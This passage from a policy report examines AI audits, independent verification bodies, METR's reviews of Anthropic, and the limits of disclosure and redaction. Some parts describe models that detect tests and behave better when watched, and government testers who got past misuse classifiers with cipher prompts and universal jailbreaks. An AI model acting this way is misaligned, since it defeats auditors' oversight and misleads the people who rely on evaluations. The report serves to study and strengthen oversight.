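- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the rules;
- the auditors' names and any conflicts of interest;
- the methods the auditors used and the kind of information they reviewed;
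- the lead auditor's signature.

The description of methods may be the most useful part of an audit report for outsiders. It should show whether the auditor examined raw test results or read the company's policies and interviewed a manager.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state, which has a right to request access only to a redacted version. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests. Legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation, but the audit section gives them no right to demand one. If a company redacted too much, the officials who could challenge it might not know what was missing.

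Audits also create a legal risk for the companies. The law firm Cooley warns that a report could show regulators where a company's practices depart from its policies, and could serve as evidence in lawsuits. The firm advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which lets a company keep some communications with its lawyers confidential. This is ordinary advice, but a company that routed its most candid safety discussions through lawyers might then try to withhold them from the auditor, a possibility the audit section doesn't address.

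Illinois has partly protected its audits from being replaced by something weaker. The state can let developers comply through a federal law or guidance document only if that law or document requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

### Independent verification organisations

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, contains two outside checks. The first is a yearly compliance audit for large frontier developers. Much of its wording matches the Illinois law, but the audit would cover only whether the company followed its framework, not whether its transparency reports were accurate. Auditors would have better access than under the Illinois law, because they could also see the company's systems and talk to its staff.

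The second check would apply only to very large frontier developers, roughly five companies. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would continually assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models that the company used only internally.

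To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit a plan explaining its tests and methods, how it would prescribe corrections and check that companies made them, how it would keep its methods up to date, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

The standard for these assessments is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Roughly, a model passes if

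expected benefits > probability of a catastrophe × harm if it happens.

Suppose a model's benefits were equivalent to saving five lives a year, and its only danger was an attack that would kill 10,000 people. An IVO that put the yearly chance of the attack at one in a million would expect 0.01 deaths a year and pass the model. An IVO that put it at one in a thousand would expect 10 deaths a year and fail it. Nobody can yet estimate such a probability well enough to show which IVO is right. The definition also allows a more useful model to carry more risk, and doesn't specify whether the developer's profits count as a benefit.

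A company would have to give an IVO prompt access to the unredacted materials, records, systems and staff it requested, and could impose only reasonable, narrowly tailored security rules. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, so readers could see where a company had refused to hand something over.

The IVO would report at least every six months. A report that recommended changes would lead to the following steps:

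1. On day 0, the company and the Under Secretary receive the report at the same time, so the company can't soften it first.
2. By day 14, the company tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. By day 30, the company sends the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

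If officials thought a redaction was too broad, they could ask the Under Secretary to review it against the full text. The IVO would have to send a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. If it concluded that inadequate safeguards created an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then consider an emergency order.

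The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence, if it departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work, or if technology made its methods obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the company failed to make. This exception would give IVOs a good reason to put their doubts in writing, but perhaps also to list every minor one in case it proved important.

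The bill would make a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless somebody could prove wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Without immunity, few organisations would take on the work, because they would risk bankruptcy over another company's model. But the threat of lawsuits is one of the main pressures on financial auditors to be careful, and IVOs would rarely face it. The pressure on them would depend largely on whether the Under Secretary was willing to revoke licences in a market with very few firms.

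The scheme could also start late. A company would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licensed one that had room for a client. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days that the bill allows and the first licence followed immediately, the deadline would fall about 18 months after the bill became law. If no organisation qualified for a licence, companies would not need an assessment.

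### Where lawmakers left audits out

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to undergo yearly third-party audits of compliance with their own safety protocols, following a recommendation from the California Report. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly explains that the requirement would have begun only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later removed it to address opposition, according to an Assembly analysis from September 2025.

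New York followed a similar course. As introduced, the RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire auditors and send yearly reports to the state's Attorney General, according to MultiState, but the final version doesn't. Both states still require a large developer to disclose how far it involved outside evaluators in assessing a model, though a developer could truthfully answer that it involved none.

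The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a requirement. Its safety and security chapter normally expects signatories to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. A company can do without them if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also do so if it searched early and found no one qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Both exceptions are sensible in principle, because a slightly improved model may not need a new outside review and qualified evaluators may not be available. But the company makes the first judgement on whether each exception applies, and it may have little reason to search hard for evaluators.

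### Levels of access

An auditor's conclusions depend on what the auditor can see. With "black-box" access, an auditor can send the model prompts and read its answers, much as a customer can. Stephen Casper and colleagues make the standard case for broader access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argue that auditors also need access to the model's internal workings and to information about how the company built and used it.

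| Access | What an auditor can do | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send prompts and study the answers | Abilities that the model refuses to show, and behaviour that only unusual prompts set off |
| Internals and fine-tuning | Examine the model's calculations as it answers, or train it further to remove its refusals | How staff use the model, and whether the safeguards around it work |
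| Documents and staff | Read test logs, incident records and internal messages, and interview employees | Anything that nobody recorded and nobody mentions |

Suppose an auditor asks a model 500 questions about making a virus more dangerous, and it refuses to answer any of them. The auditor can't tell from queries alone whether the model is unable to answer or has only been trained to refuse. If the auditor fine-tunes a copy on a small number of example answers, it might turn out to answer many such questions correctly. This would matter because anyone who stole the weights could do the same. The company's documents might then show that its own staff had found this months earlier, or that it had tested a different version from the one it sold.

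Auditors benefit from having all three kinds of access. Documents may help them choose which tests to run, and those tests may reveal a problem that the documents omit.

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. They also come too late to prevent harm from internal use, and they reveal little about risks from the company's procedures, such as gaps in its monitoring. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It is preparing to do this work itself and would benefit if companies agreed, but the Hugging Face example supports its case.

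Because access varies so much, readers learn little from the word "audited". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. If every audit report stated its level, readers would know whether the auditor could have detected deliberate deception or had mostly taken the company's word. The Illinois statute does not require a level, though an auditor could state one in the account of methods.

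### METR's reviews

The non-profit METR has done some of the deepest outside checks so far. They show what better access can achieve, though none was a legal audit.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the evaluators redacted and unredacted drafts of its report on whether two Claude models might sabotage people's work. The evaluators followed up on the report's arguments and obtained further private evidence, in writing and in conversation, which readers of the public report could not have done.

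METR (2026) later examined part of another Anthropic risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey had too few respondents, poorly framed questions and answer options that were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate it.

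Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. This result is more useful than a simple pass or fail, because a company that is right for poor reasons may be wrong if it uses the same reasoning about a more capable model. METR published both its original review and an updated one, so readers can see what it criticised before Anthropic revised the report.

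In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint exercise on the risk of misaligned AI agents inside AI developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

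In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees working space in its offices, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company could not veto their conclusions but could require them to remove some sensitive information.

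METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR's agreement with Anthropic let it disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

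METR had much closer access to Anthropic in October than in the spring but could show the public less of the evidence that mattered, partly because details of how a company speeds up its research are unusually valuable to rivals. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, which is still much better than having to trust Anthropic's alone.

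Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends the approach as a way to be publicly accountable for information that the company can't publish because criminals could use it or it is commercially sensitive. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

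So far, the arrangement has produced meaningful scrutiny but weak oversight. METR has criticised Anthropic in public and can reveal when missing evidence matters. However, Anthropic chooses its evaluators and decides which confidential details they must remove, and no statute requires it to keep those evaluators or act on their findings. An evaluator who found something alarming could publish a warning, but only a government could force the company to respond.

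### How many claims to check

METR found the miscounted survey answer while reviewing one section of one report. An auditor responsible for a whole company can't examine everything that closely and will usually have to check a sample.

Suppose that 5% of a company's claims are false and the auditor picks claims at random. Each has a 95% chance of being true, so the chance that the auditor checks *n* claims and finds nothing wrong is about

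0.95^*n*.

If 5% of a company's claims are false, an auditor who checks 20 of them at random has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of finding nothing wrong and giving the company a clean result. Checking 60 claims lowers that chance to about 5%. Rarer falsehoods are much harder to catch. If only 1% of the claims were false, an auditor who checked 60 would miss them all 55% of the time, and would have to check about 300 to bring that down to 5%.

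An auditor can therefore find no errors in a sample even when some of the other claims are false. As a rule of thumb, if *n* randomly chosen claims contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 3/*n* of all the claims are false. For a sample of 60, that limit is 5%, so if the company has made 1,000 claims in its framework, transparency reports and internal summaries, nearly 50 could still be false.

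The calculation also holds only if the auditor recognises every false claim they check. If a false claim looks true half the time, perhaps because the auditor sees only a summary of the test, the chance of finding nothing in 60 checks rises from 5% to 22%. Better access can help as much as a larger sample. An auditor who could read the raw logs and recognise every false claim would be more likely to find one in 30 checks than an auditor who recognised only half would be in 50.

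Random selection is also essential. If the company chooses which records to show, it can choose 60 true claims, and the auditor learns almost nothing about the rest. But the calculation counts every false claim as one error, whether the claim is about the languages a model supports or whether it can help build a weapon. It would therefore make sense for an auditor to check every claim about weapons tests, theft of weights and loss of control, and to sample the hundreds of less important ones.

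### Who pays, and who is qualified?

Companies usually pay their own auditors, and an auditor who is too strict may lose next year's contract. Illinois bans payments that depend on the audit's result, but it lets a company replace its auditor every year. IVOs would face the same pressure from their clients, though the threat of losing their licence would discourage leniency.

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed an open letter with stricter conditions, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want AI companies to use only evaluators that:

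- no frontier AI company owns or governs;
- do no other significant business with such companies;
- accept no reward that depends on their findings;
- keep full editorial control of what they write.

They also ask each company to bring in several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for one friendly evaluator to dominate the assessment.

Anthropic accepts part of this, saying that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it. It works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Large consulting firms often sell many services to the technology industry, so they may find it hard to meet the condition about other business.

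METR avoids the problem of fees because it relies on donations. But AI companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free, which it needs for its research as well as its reviews. A company could withdraw both after a harsh report. METR's policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove, which helps readers judge a particular report but doesn't make METR less dependent on access.

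A stronger remedy would be for a regulator to assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. None of the three audits in the earlier table works this way. The levy should be fairly easy to collect, since the New York and Illinois laws will require large developers to pay fees from January 2027.

The shortage of qualified people may be harder to fix. California's legislators once thought that the industry would need until 2030, while the White House has asked companies to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. The people who understand frontier models best often work for the companies that make them, or could earn more there. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the number of IVOs, their independence and whether they could meet demand.

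Dividing the work would help, because accountants could check dates, approvals and records while scarce specialists run the tests and judge the thresholds. The bill would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment in this way while remaining responsible for all of it. A legal duty to be audited would also give audit firms a reason to train people, because they could count on having clients. But if every company needs an auditor at once, many reports in the first few years will probably be shallow.

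### Immature methods and models that notice tests

Even a well-staffed, independent auditor needs a reliable way to measure danger. In the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor who follows last year's best practice perfectly could still miss an ability that models have only gained since then.

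In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra sees a useful role for outside evaluators but argues that much of the talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make standard claims about risk that anyone could clearly prove or disprove. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks nobody can develop proper safety standards while the evidence stays hidden and the public has to rely on experts' opaque judgement.

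This is a strong objection to asking auditors to judge whether a framework is good enough. An IVO could follow every rule and still base its opinion on guesswork. The objection is much weaker against the other two questions. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to find out whether a company ran the tests it promised or reported the scores correctly. The lack of clear claims is a problem for those questions too, but audits may reduce it, because an auditor who reports that a promise is too vague to check gives the company a reason to write a clearer one.

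Cotra's argument also supports publishing as much of the auditors' evidence as possible, so that other researchers can improve the methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in the EconoTimes report that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A test that a second team can repeat is stronger evidence than even a well-informed impression formed inside the company's offices. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

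Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research lists this "evaluation awareness" among the main limits of testing a finished model. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is. More tests of the same kind won't help, because the model may detect those too. The sampling calculation also fails, because the auditor's sample contains none of the model's ordinary behaviour.

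Auditors have two partial ways to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested. They can look for signs of this recognition in the model's internal calculations, then suppress those signals and see whether its behaviour changes. They can also study records of the model's real work, where it is less likely to treat the situation as a test. Either method may not work, because the tools for reading a model's internals are imperfect and a model might behave well whenever it detects signs of monitoring. However, OpenAI did find the Medicare breach by searching the logs of past runs, almost eight weeks after it happened. An outside evaluator with access to the same logs could have started searching in June.

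## How do disclosure duties fit with security and access controls?

Most disclosure doesn't weaken security. A company can say how many people are allowed to copy its model, and who last tested its defences, without helping a thief. Disclosure conflicts with security over a smaller set of details, such as how a safeguard detects misuse or which questions a weapons test contains. Legislators have dealt with this by letting developers redact protected details before publication. In California, New York and Illinois, though, no official automatically sees what a developer removes.

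### Disclosing how a company protects its weights

A model's weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to make and cheap to use. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief could also use the copy without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. According to RAND, one leading model, and perhaps two, had leaked by 2024 and could not be recovered.

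All three state laws require a large developer's safety framework to describe how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer by staff or outsiders. The phrase could mean the weights of unreleased models, or any weights that the company hasn't published. The second reading makes more sense, because customers can use a released model online without receiving its weights. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, avoids this ambiguity by referring to "nonpublic" weights.

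None of these texts sets a minimum standard of security, but whatever a large developer promises in its framework is binding. If the framework requires two managers to approve every copy of the weights and an engineer copies them without that approval, the company has broken the law even if nobody steals anything.

A developer in California must tell the public how it protects its model weights, but may not have to tell anyone if they are stolen, because the state laws require developers to report a theft of weights only if somebody is hurt. After a theft, the developer would still have to be careful about claiming that its weights were safe, since that could be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights within 72 hours, whether or not it hurt anyone.

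Developers can safely describe the main protections in general terms:

- Few people can copy the weights. Most employees only need to send the model prompts, so the company can give them an interface that returns answers but can't export the file.
- Logs record every attempt to read or move the weights, and somebody outside the team that manages them reviews the logs.
- Duties are separate, so that nobody can copy the weights alone. One person might request a copy and another approve it.
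- Outside specialists audit the defences or try to break through them.

Companies could start on several security measures at once. RAND recommends cutting the number of people with access, setting up programmes against insider threats, and hiring outsiders to imitate likely attackers.

The size of the file also helps the defenders. The company in the earlier worked example has a model with a trillion parameters, which would take up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a thief could copy it in about four and a half hours. If the company limited outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the file to one megabit a second, copying it would take about six months, and somebody would probably notice. The company could disclose that it has such a limit without revealing which computers those are.

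### RAND's security levels

A company that promises "strong security" hasn't said which attackers it expects to stop. RAND's report gave companies and officials a common scale for describing this. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at frontier AI companies, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each method of theft. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

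*Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a five-level security scale. Level 1 stops only amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and level 5 is for a company that a foreign state has made a priority target. The speaker also says that researchers sometimes still keep model weights on their own laptops, which readers would not guess from a general promise of strong security.

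RAND's experts sometimes disagreed significantly, and the levels depend more on their judgement than on measured rates of break-ins. Still, a published level is much more informative than a promise of "appropriate" protection. If a company says that it meets level 3, readers learn that it doesn't expect to stop a determined intelligence service, but the service itself probably learns little that it couldn't have guessed. The state laws don't require companies to use the scale, and companies may overrate their own security, so a claim is most credible when an outside auditor has checked it.

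*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale for weights to cover know-how, the techniques that make models cheaper or better. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen technique could save a rival a great deal of computing. A technique is also harder to guard than a huge file of weights, because an employee can give it away in a conversation or a conference talk. The two lowest levels for know-how need little more than ordinary good practice, while the two highest may need shielded buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel.

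The main protection for know-how is compartmentalisation, in which each employee knows only part of the work. This can conflict with transparency. An employee who sees only part of a project is less likely to notice that a safety report omits something, and an evaluator who needs to see the whole project becomes another person who could leak it. But a company doesn't have to guard everything equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2, which would leave more room for outside scrutiny.

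### When secrecy protects and when it doesn't

Whether to publish a detail depends mostly on who could use it.

| Information | Who gains if it is public | Main danger | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Customers, researchers and officials | Thieves learn which models are worth stealing | The public |
| Safeguard designs | Researchers who can find weaknesses | Attackers learn what to avoid | A general account for the public, with details for vetted testers |
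| Hazardous test details | Very few people | Someone learns how to make a weapon | Named staff and vetted specialists |
| Where the weights are, and who can reach them | Almost nobody | Theft | Security staff and their auditors |
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Competitors and some researchers | The company loses its advantage, and rivals speed up | Regulators and auditors, if the details affect safety |

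The argument for secrecy is that attackers read what companies publish. Someone who knows how a filter detects dangerous requests can word a request to get past it.

Computer security specialists have long argued that secrecy also hides flaws from people who would help fix them. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Today, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and publishes the details later, often after about 90 days, which gives the maker both time to fix the flaw and a deadline.

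There is some evidence that showing AI safeguards to skilled outsiders helps strengthen them. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the classifiers that screen for misuse. The testers found several ways around them, including requests written in cipher and "universal jailbreaks", which are prompts that defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request. The companies then used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. This evidence doesn't support publishing safeguards, since only a few trusted testers had access.

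How far the computer security argument applies to AI depends on whether the developer can fix what outsiders find. If a company runs its model on its own computers, it can update a faulty filter for every user within hours, so outside testing is very useful. A flaw in the model's trained behaviour is harder to fix because no single line of code causes it, and blocking one harmful prompt may leave hundreds of similar ones. The company may therefore reasonably need longer than 90 days before anyone publishes the details. But if a model has produced a working method for making a pathogen, secrecy is the better protection, because no update can remove the method from the minds of people who have read it.

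Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. A company can usually publish the written principles it trains a model to follow without exposing a specific weakness. It should be more careful about publishing the settings of a monitor that looks for sabotage.

### The redaction clauses

California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical redaction clauses. The FRONTIER Act has one clause for documents that developers publish about themselves and another for reports by independent verification organisations (IVOs).

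| | The three state laws | FRONTIER Act, developers' documents | FRONTIER Act, IVO reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" | Mostly the same as for developers' documents, plus personal privacy |
| Limit | Redactions must be "necessary" | None stated | Only as far as "reasonably necessary" |
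| Explanation | Character and justification of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Character and justification | Character and justification |
| How long the developer keeps the full text | Five years | At least five years after publication | At least five years after the assessment |
| Who in government sees the full text | Nobody automatically | The Under Secretary automatically | The Under Secretary automatically, and the US Attorney General on request |

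The grounds for redaction are broad, and "trade secrets" is probably the easiest to stretch. A company could argue that a poor test result is commercially valuable because competitors would like to know it. The FRONTIER Act's extra ground could cover almost anything about safeguards, and the clause for developers' documents doesn't require redactions to be necessary. In that respect, the bill would give companies more freedom than the state laws do.

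The state laws are weaker on explanations. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This makes sense when the explanation would reveal the secret. A company could safely say that it removed the address of the building where it stores the weights, but saying that it removed details of an unfixed flaw in its login system would invite an attack. However, a company that wants to avoid questions could also use the exception to justify a vague explanation.

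The five years for which the final RAISE Act requires developers to keep unredacted frameworks may be too short. An earlier version in the New York State Assembly would have made a developer keep its full safety protocol for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Suppose a company publishes a redacted framework in March 2027 and offers the model it covers until March 2034. The earlier version would have required it to keep the full text until 2039. Under the final law, if the five years start at publication, it could destroy the text in March 2032, while still offering the model. The Illinois General Assembly kept the longer period for audit reports but not for frameworks.

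Clauses in one section of the FRONTIER Act also conflict over audits. A developer that redacts any publication the section requires must send the Under Secretary the full version. But the section's provisions on compliance audits mention only a redacted copy, even when the Under Secretary asks to see the report.

### Who can detect an unjustified redaction?

Readers can detect an unjustified redaction only indirectly, by comparing what different companies disclose. If four companies publish how many people took part in a biology test and a fifth redacts the number as a trade secret, the fifth company's justification looks weak. This comparison works only while most companies are fairly open.

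People who have seen the full text can better judge whether a redaction was necessary. In California, a safety employee who reports an unnecessary redaction to the Attorney General would probably have whistleblower protection, because the redaction could violate SB 53. The Attorney General could then demand the full text in an investigation, but only with some reason to suspect a problem.

Illinois auditors will see the full versions from 2028. The section they audit includes the redaction clause, so they should also check whether each redaction was necessary. A ban on taking notes could make this difficult. According to The X Radio, later amendments to the bill answered concerns from Anthropic and others, partly by clarifying how auditors must protect proprietary information.

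The FRONTIER Act would be stronger because the Under Secretary's staff could compare both versions of a document without waiting for a tip. They would need time and expertise to do this well. Their computers would also be an obvious target, because they would hold secrets from every major developer. The bill requires a secure way to submit IVO reports and other sensitive information, and the government should probably meet the same security standards it expects of the companies.

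A company can avoid most of these checks by never writing the sensitive detail into the document. The state laws require only summaries of risk assessments in the transparency report, and a developer must explain what it redacts but not what it leaves out of a summary. A company that writes "we tested for biological risks and found them acceptable" can therefore omit a bad score without disclosing the omission, although it would have to acknowledge blacking the score out. An official with the unredacted report would learn no more than anyone else. Clear rules about what a report must contain would do more to prevent this than a stricter redaction clause.

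### One test for four audiences

Companies can often give different audiences different amounts of detail instead of choosing between publication and secrecy. This is usually called graded disclosure, and Charnock and colleagues recommend it for internal models.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help a novice with part of making a biological weapon. It recruits 120 people with no laboratory training and asks them to plan a harmless procedure that needs similar skills. Half can use only the internet, while the other half can also use a version of the model without safeguards. Twelve people in the first group succeed, compared with 21 in the second.

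| Audience | What it would see | What it would not see |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The purpose and design of the test, the number of people, both results, the company's risk threshold, and what it decided | The procedure, the questions and the model's answers |
| The regulator | All of that, plus results for each step, tests of the safeguards, and the full reasons for the decision | Answers that would be dangerous if they leaked |
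| The auditor | The original records, internal messages about the threshold, and a sample of questions and answers to read on the company's premises | The most dangerous answers, unless the auditor brings a vetted specialist |
| Named staff | Everything, with a log of who opened each file | Nothing |

The numbers in the public version matter a lot. The success rate rose from 20% to 35%, but if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. Because that is above the usual 5% cut-off, the company could truthfully write that it found "no statistically significant improvement". That would sound reassuring even though the test can't rule out a large effect either, since the 95% confidence interval for the model's effect runs from roughly −1 to +31 percentage points. Anyone can calculate that interval from the two success rates and the number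 of people, and none of those figures would help a terrorist.

California doesn't require this arrangement. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessment and its results, and the company could reasonably claim that its sentence about statistical significance met this requirement. The state wouldn't receive the fuller version. Starting in 2028, an Illinois auditor might see the records if they were necessary to check compliance.

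The regulator doesn't need to store everything it is entitled to examine. Officials could read the most dangerous answers at the company and take away only their conclusions, so a break-in at the agency wouldn't expose the answers. A company can also delay publication. Charnock and colleagues suggest that it could first tell regulators and auditors how an internal model is related to its public ones, then publish the information shortly afterwards.

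Structured access applies the same idea to the model itself. Approved outsiders use or study the model under set conditions, and the company keeps the weights. For example, the company might let a university team send 50,000 prompts to a version that refuses fewer requests, record the team's activity, and require the team to report dangerous findings privately first. The team can then look for problems the company never thought to test for, which it couldn't do from even the most detailed document.

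The company usually chooses who gets this access and can take it away. Other researchers have to use ordinary accounts, and they may lose those accounts or be sued if they try to break the safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues therefore support "safe harbors" for outside evaluators, which would legally protect people who test models in good faith. SB 53 protects some employees who report problems, but not outside researchers.

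### Mythos and the export directive

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model. According to CSIS, the model could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. A good argument for restricting such a model is that software makers can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar tool. Publishing the same model's test results is much less dangerous. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed detailed results, including a large jump in cyber capabilities, before releasing Mythos.

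In California, a company that gives only a few customers access to a frontier model must still publish a transparency report if those customers use the model rather than just evaluate it. A software maker that searches its own code with the model, for example, is using it.

The FRONTIER Act is less strict here because it makes an exception for confidential deployments. Dozens of companies could be using a model for a year or more before the public learned what it can do. A summary of the test results would usually be safe to publish immediately, so the bill would be better if it let developers delay only the sensitive parts.

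Mythos also changed the federal government's approach. The White House considered requiring a government review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said models with major security implications should be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary system for early government access. But on 12 June the government issued an export control directive that blocked people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos or Fable, another Anthropic model.

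A later version, Fable 5.2, was publicly available by December 2026, so the restriction on Fable apparently didn't last in its original form. The restriction still shows how quickly a government can change who can examine a model.

Citizenship is a poor test of who should study a model's safety. The British government testers who found weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers would have needed an exception to do the same work on Mythos or Fable. Many researchers at American universities aren't citizens either, and a team with one foreign member might have had to exclude that person or give up the project. The test also wouldn't have screened out criminals who are American citizens. An export rule could reduce these problems by exempting allied governments and vetted researchers of any nationality.

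Such a rule could also conflict with European law. If a model is already on the European market, the European Commission can demand access to evaluate it, and the company might then have to break either American or European rules. The company could withdraw the model from Europe, but European officials would then probably learn less about a model that might still affect people there.

Even without a government order, restricting a model to selected customers makes outside research harder. If anyone could buy access, hundreds of researchers could try to repeat the developer's tests and look for problems it missed, but under a restricted release most of them have to rely on the developer's report. Some customers may also have agreed not to publish what they find. A developer that restricts access should therefore disclose more about its testing and give some independent researchers access.

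### When the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights solves much of the access problem. Researchers can test the model without asking permission, repeat one another's experiments, and examine calculations that a company would normally keep private. Nobody can withdraw their access if they publish a critical paper. Running a very large model still requires expensive hardware, though. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, California set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could eventually help.

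A developer that releases a model's weights loses most of its control over the model. RAND points out that securing particular copies has no value once the model is public. Release can't be reversed, and it can happen without the company's consent. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. Structured access is safer because the approved researchers never hold the weights.

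Openness also helps less with fixing flaws. If a researcher finds a dangerous flaw in a published model, the developer can correct the next version but can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. Disclosing the flaw warns businesses that use those copies, but it also tells attackers about a weakness that may never be fixed.

The timing of the transparency report matters more for open models. The state laws let a developer publish the report on the day of release. If readers then find a serious mistake in the safety tests, a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published. Publishing the report a few weeks before the weights would give outsiders a chance to object while the developer could still hold the weights back.

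The state laws may not require a new report when a company publishes the weights of an existing model. Suppose a company offers a model through its website in March 2027 and releases the weights in September. The risks change a great deal, because anyone can now remove the safeguards. But a new report is due only for a new or "substantially modified" model, and the weights are the same. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by giving the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification.

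Emergency powers would be of little use once outsiders had copies of a model's weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order to suspend a model would bind its developer, related companies, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. It wouldn't bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was running them at home. Export controls have the same weakness, because a government can stop a company from serving foreign customers but can't recall a file those customers already have.

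## Does mandatory disclosure change what companies do?

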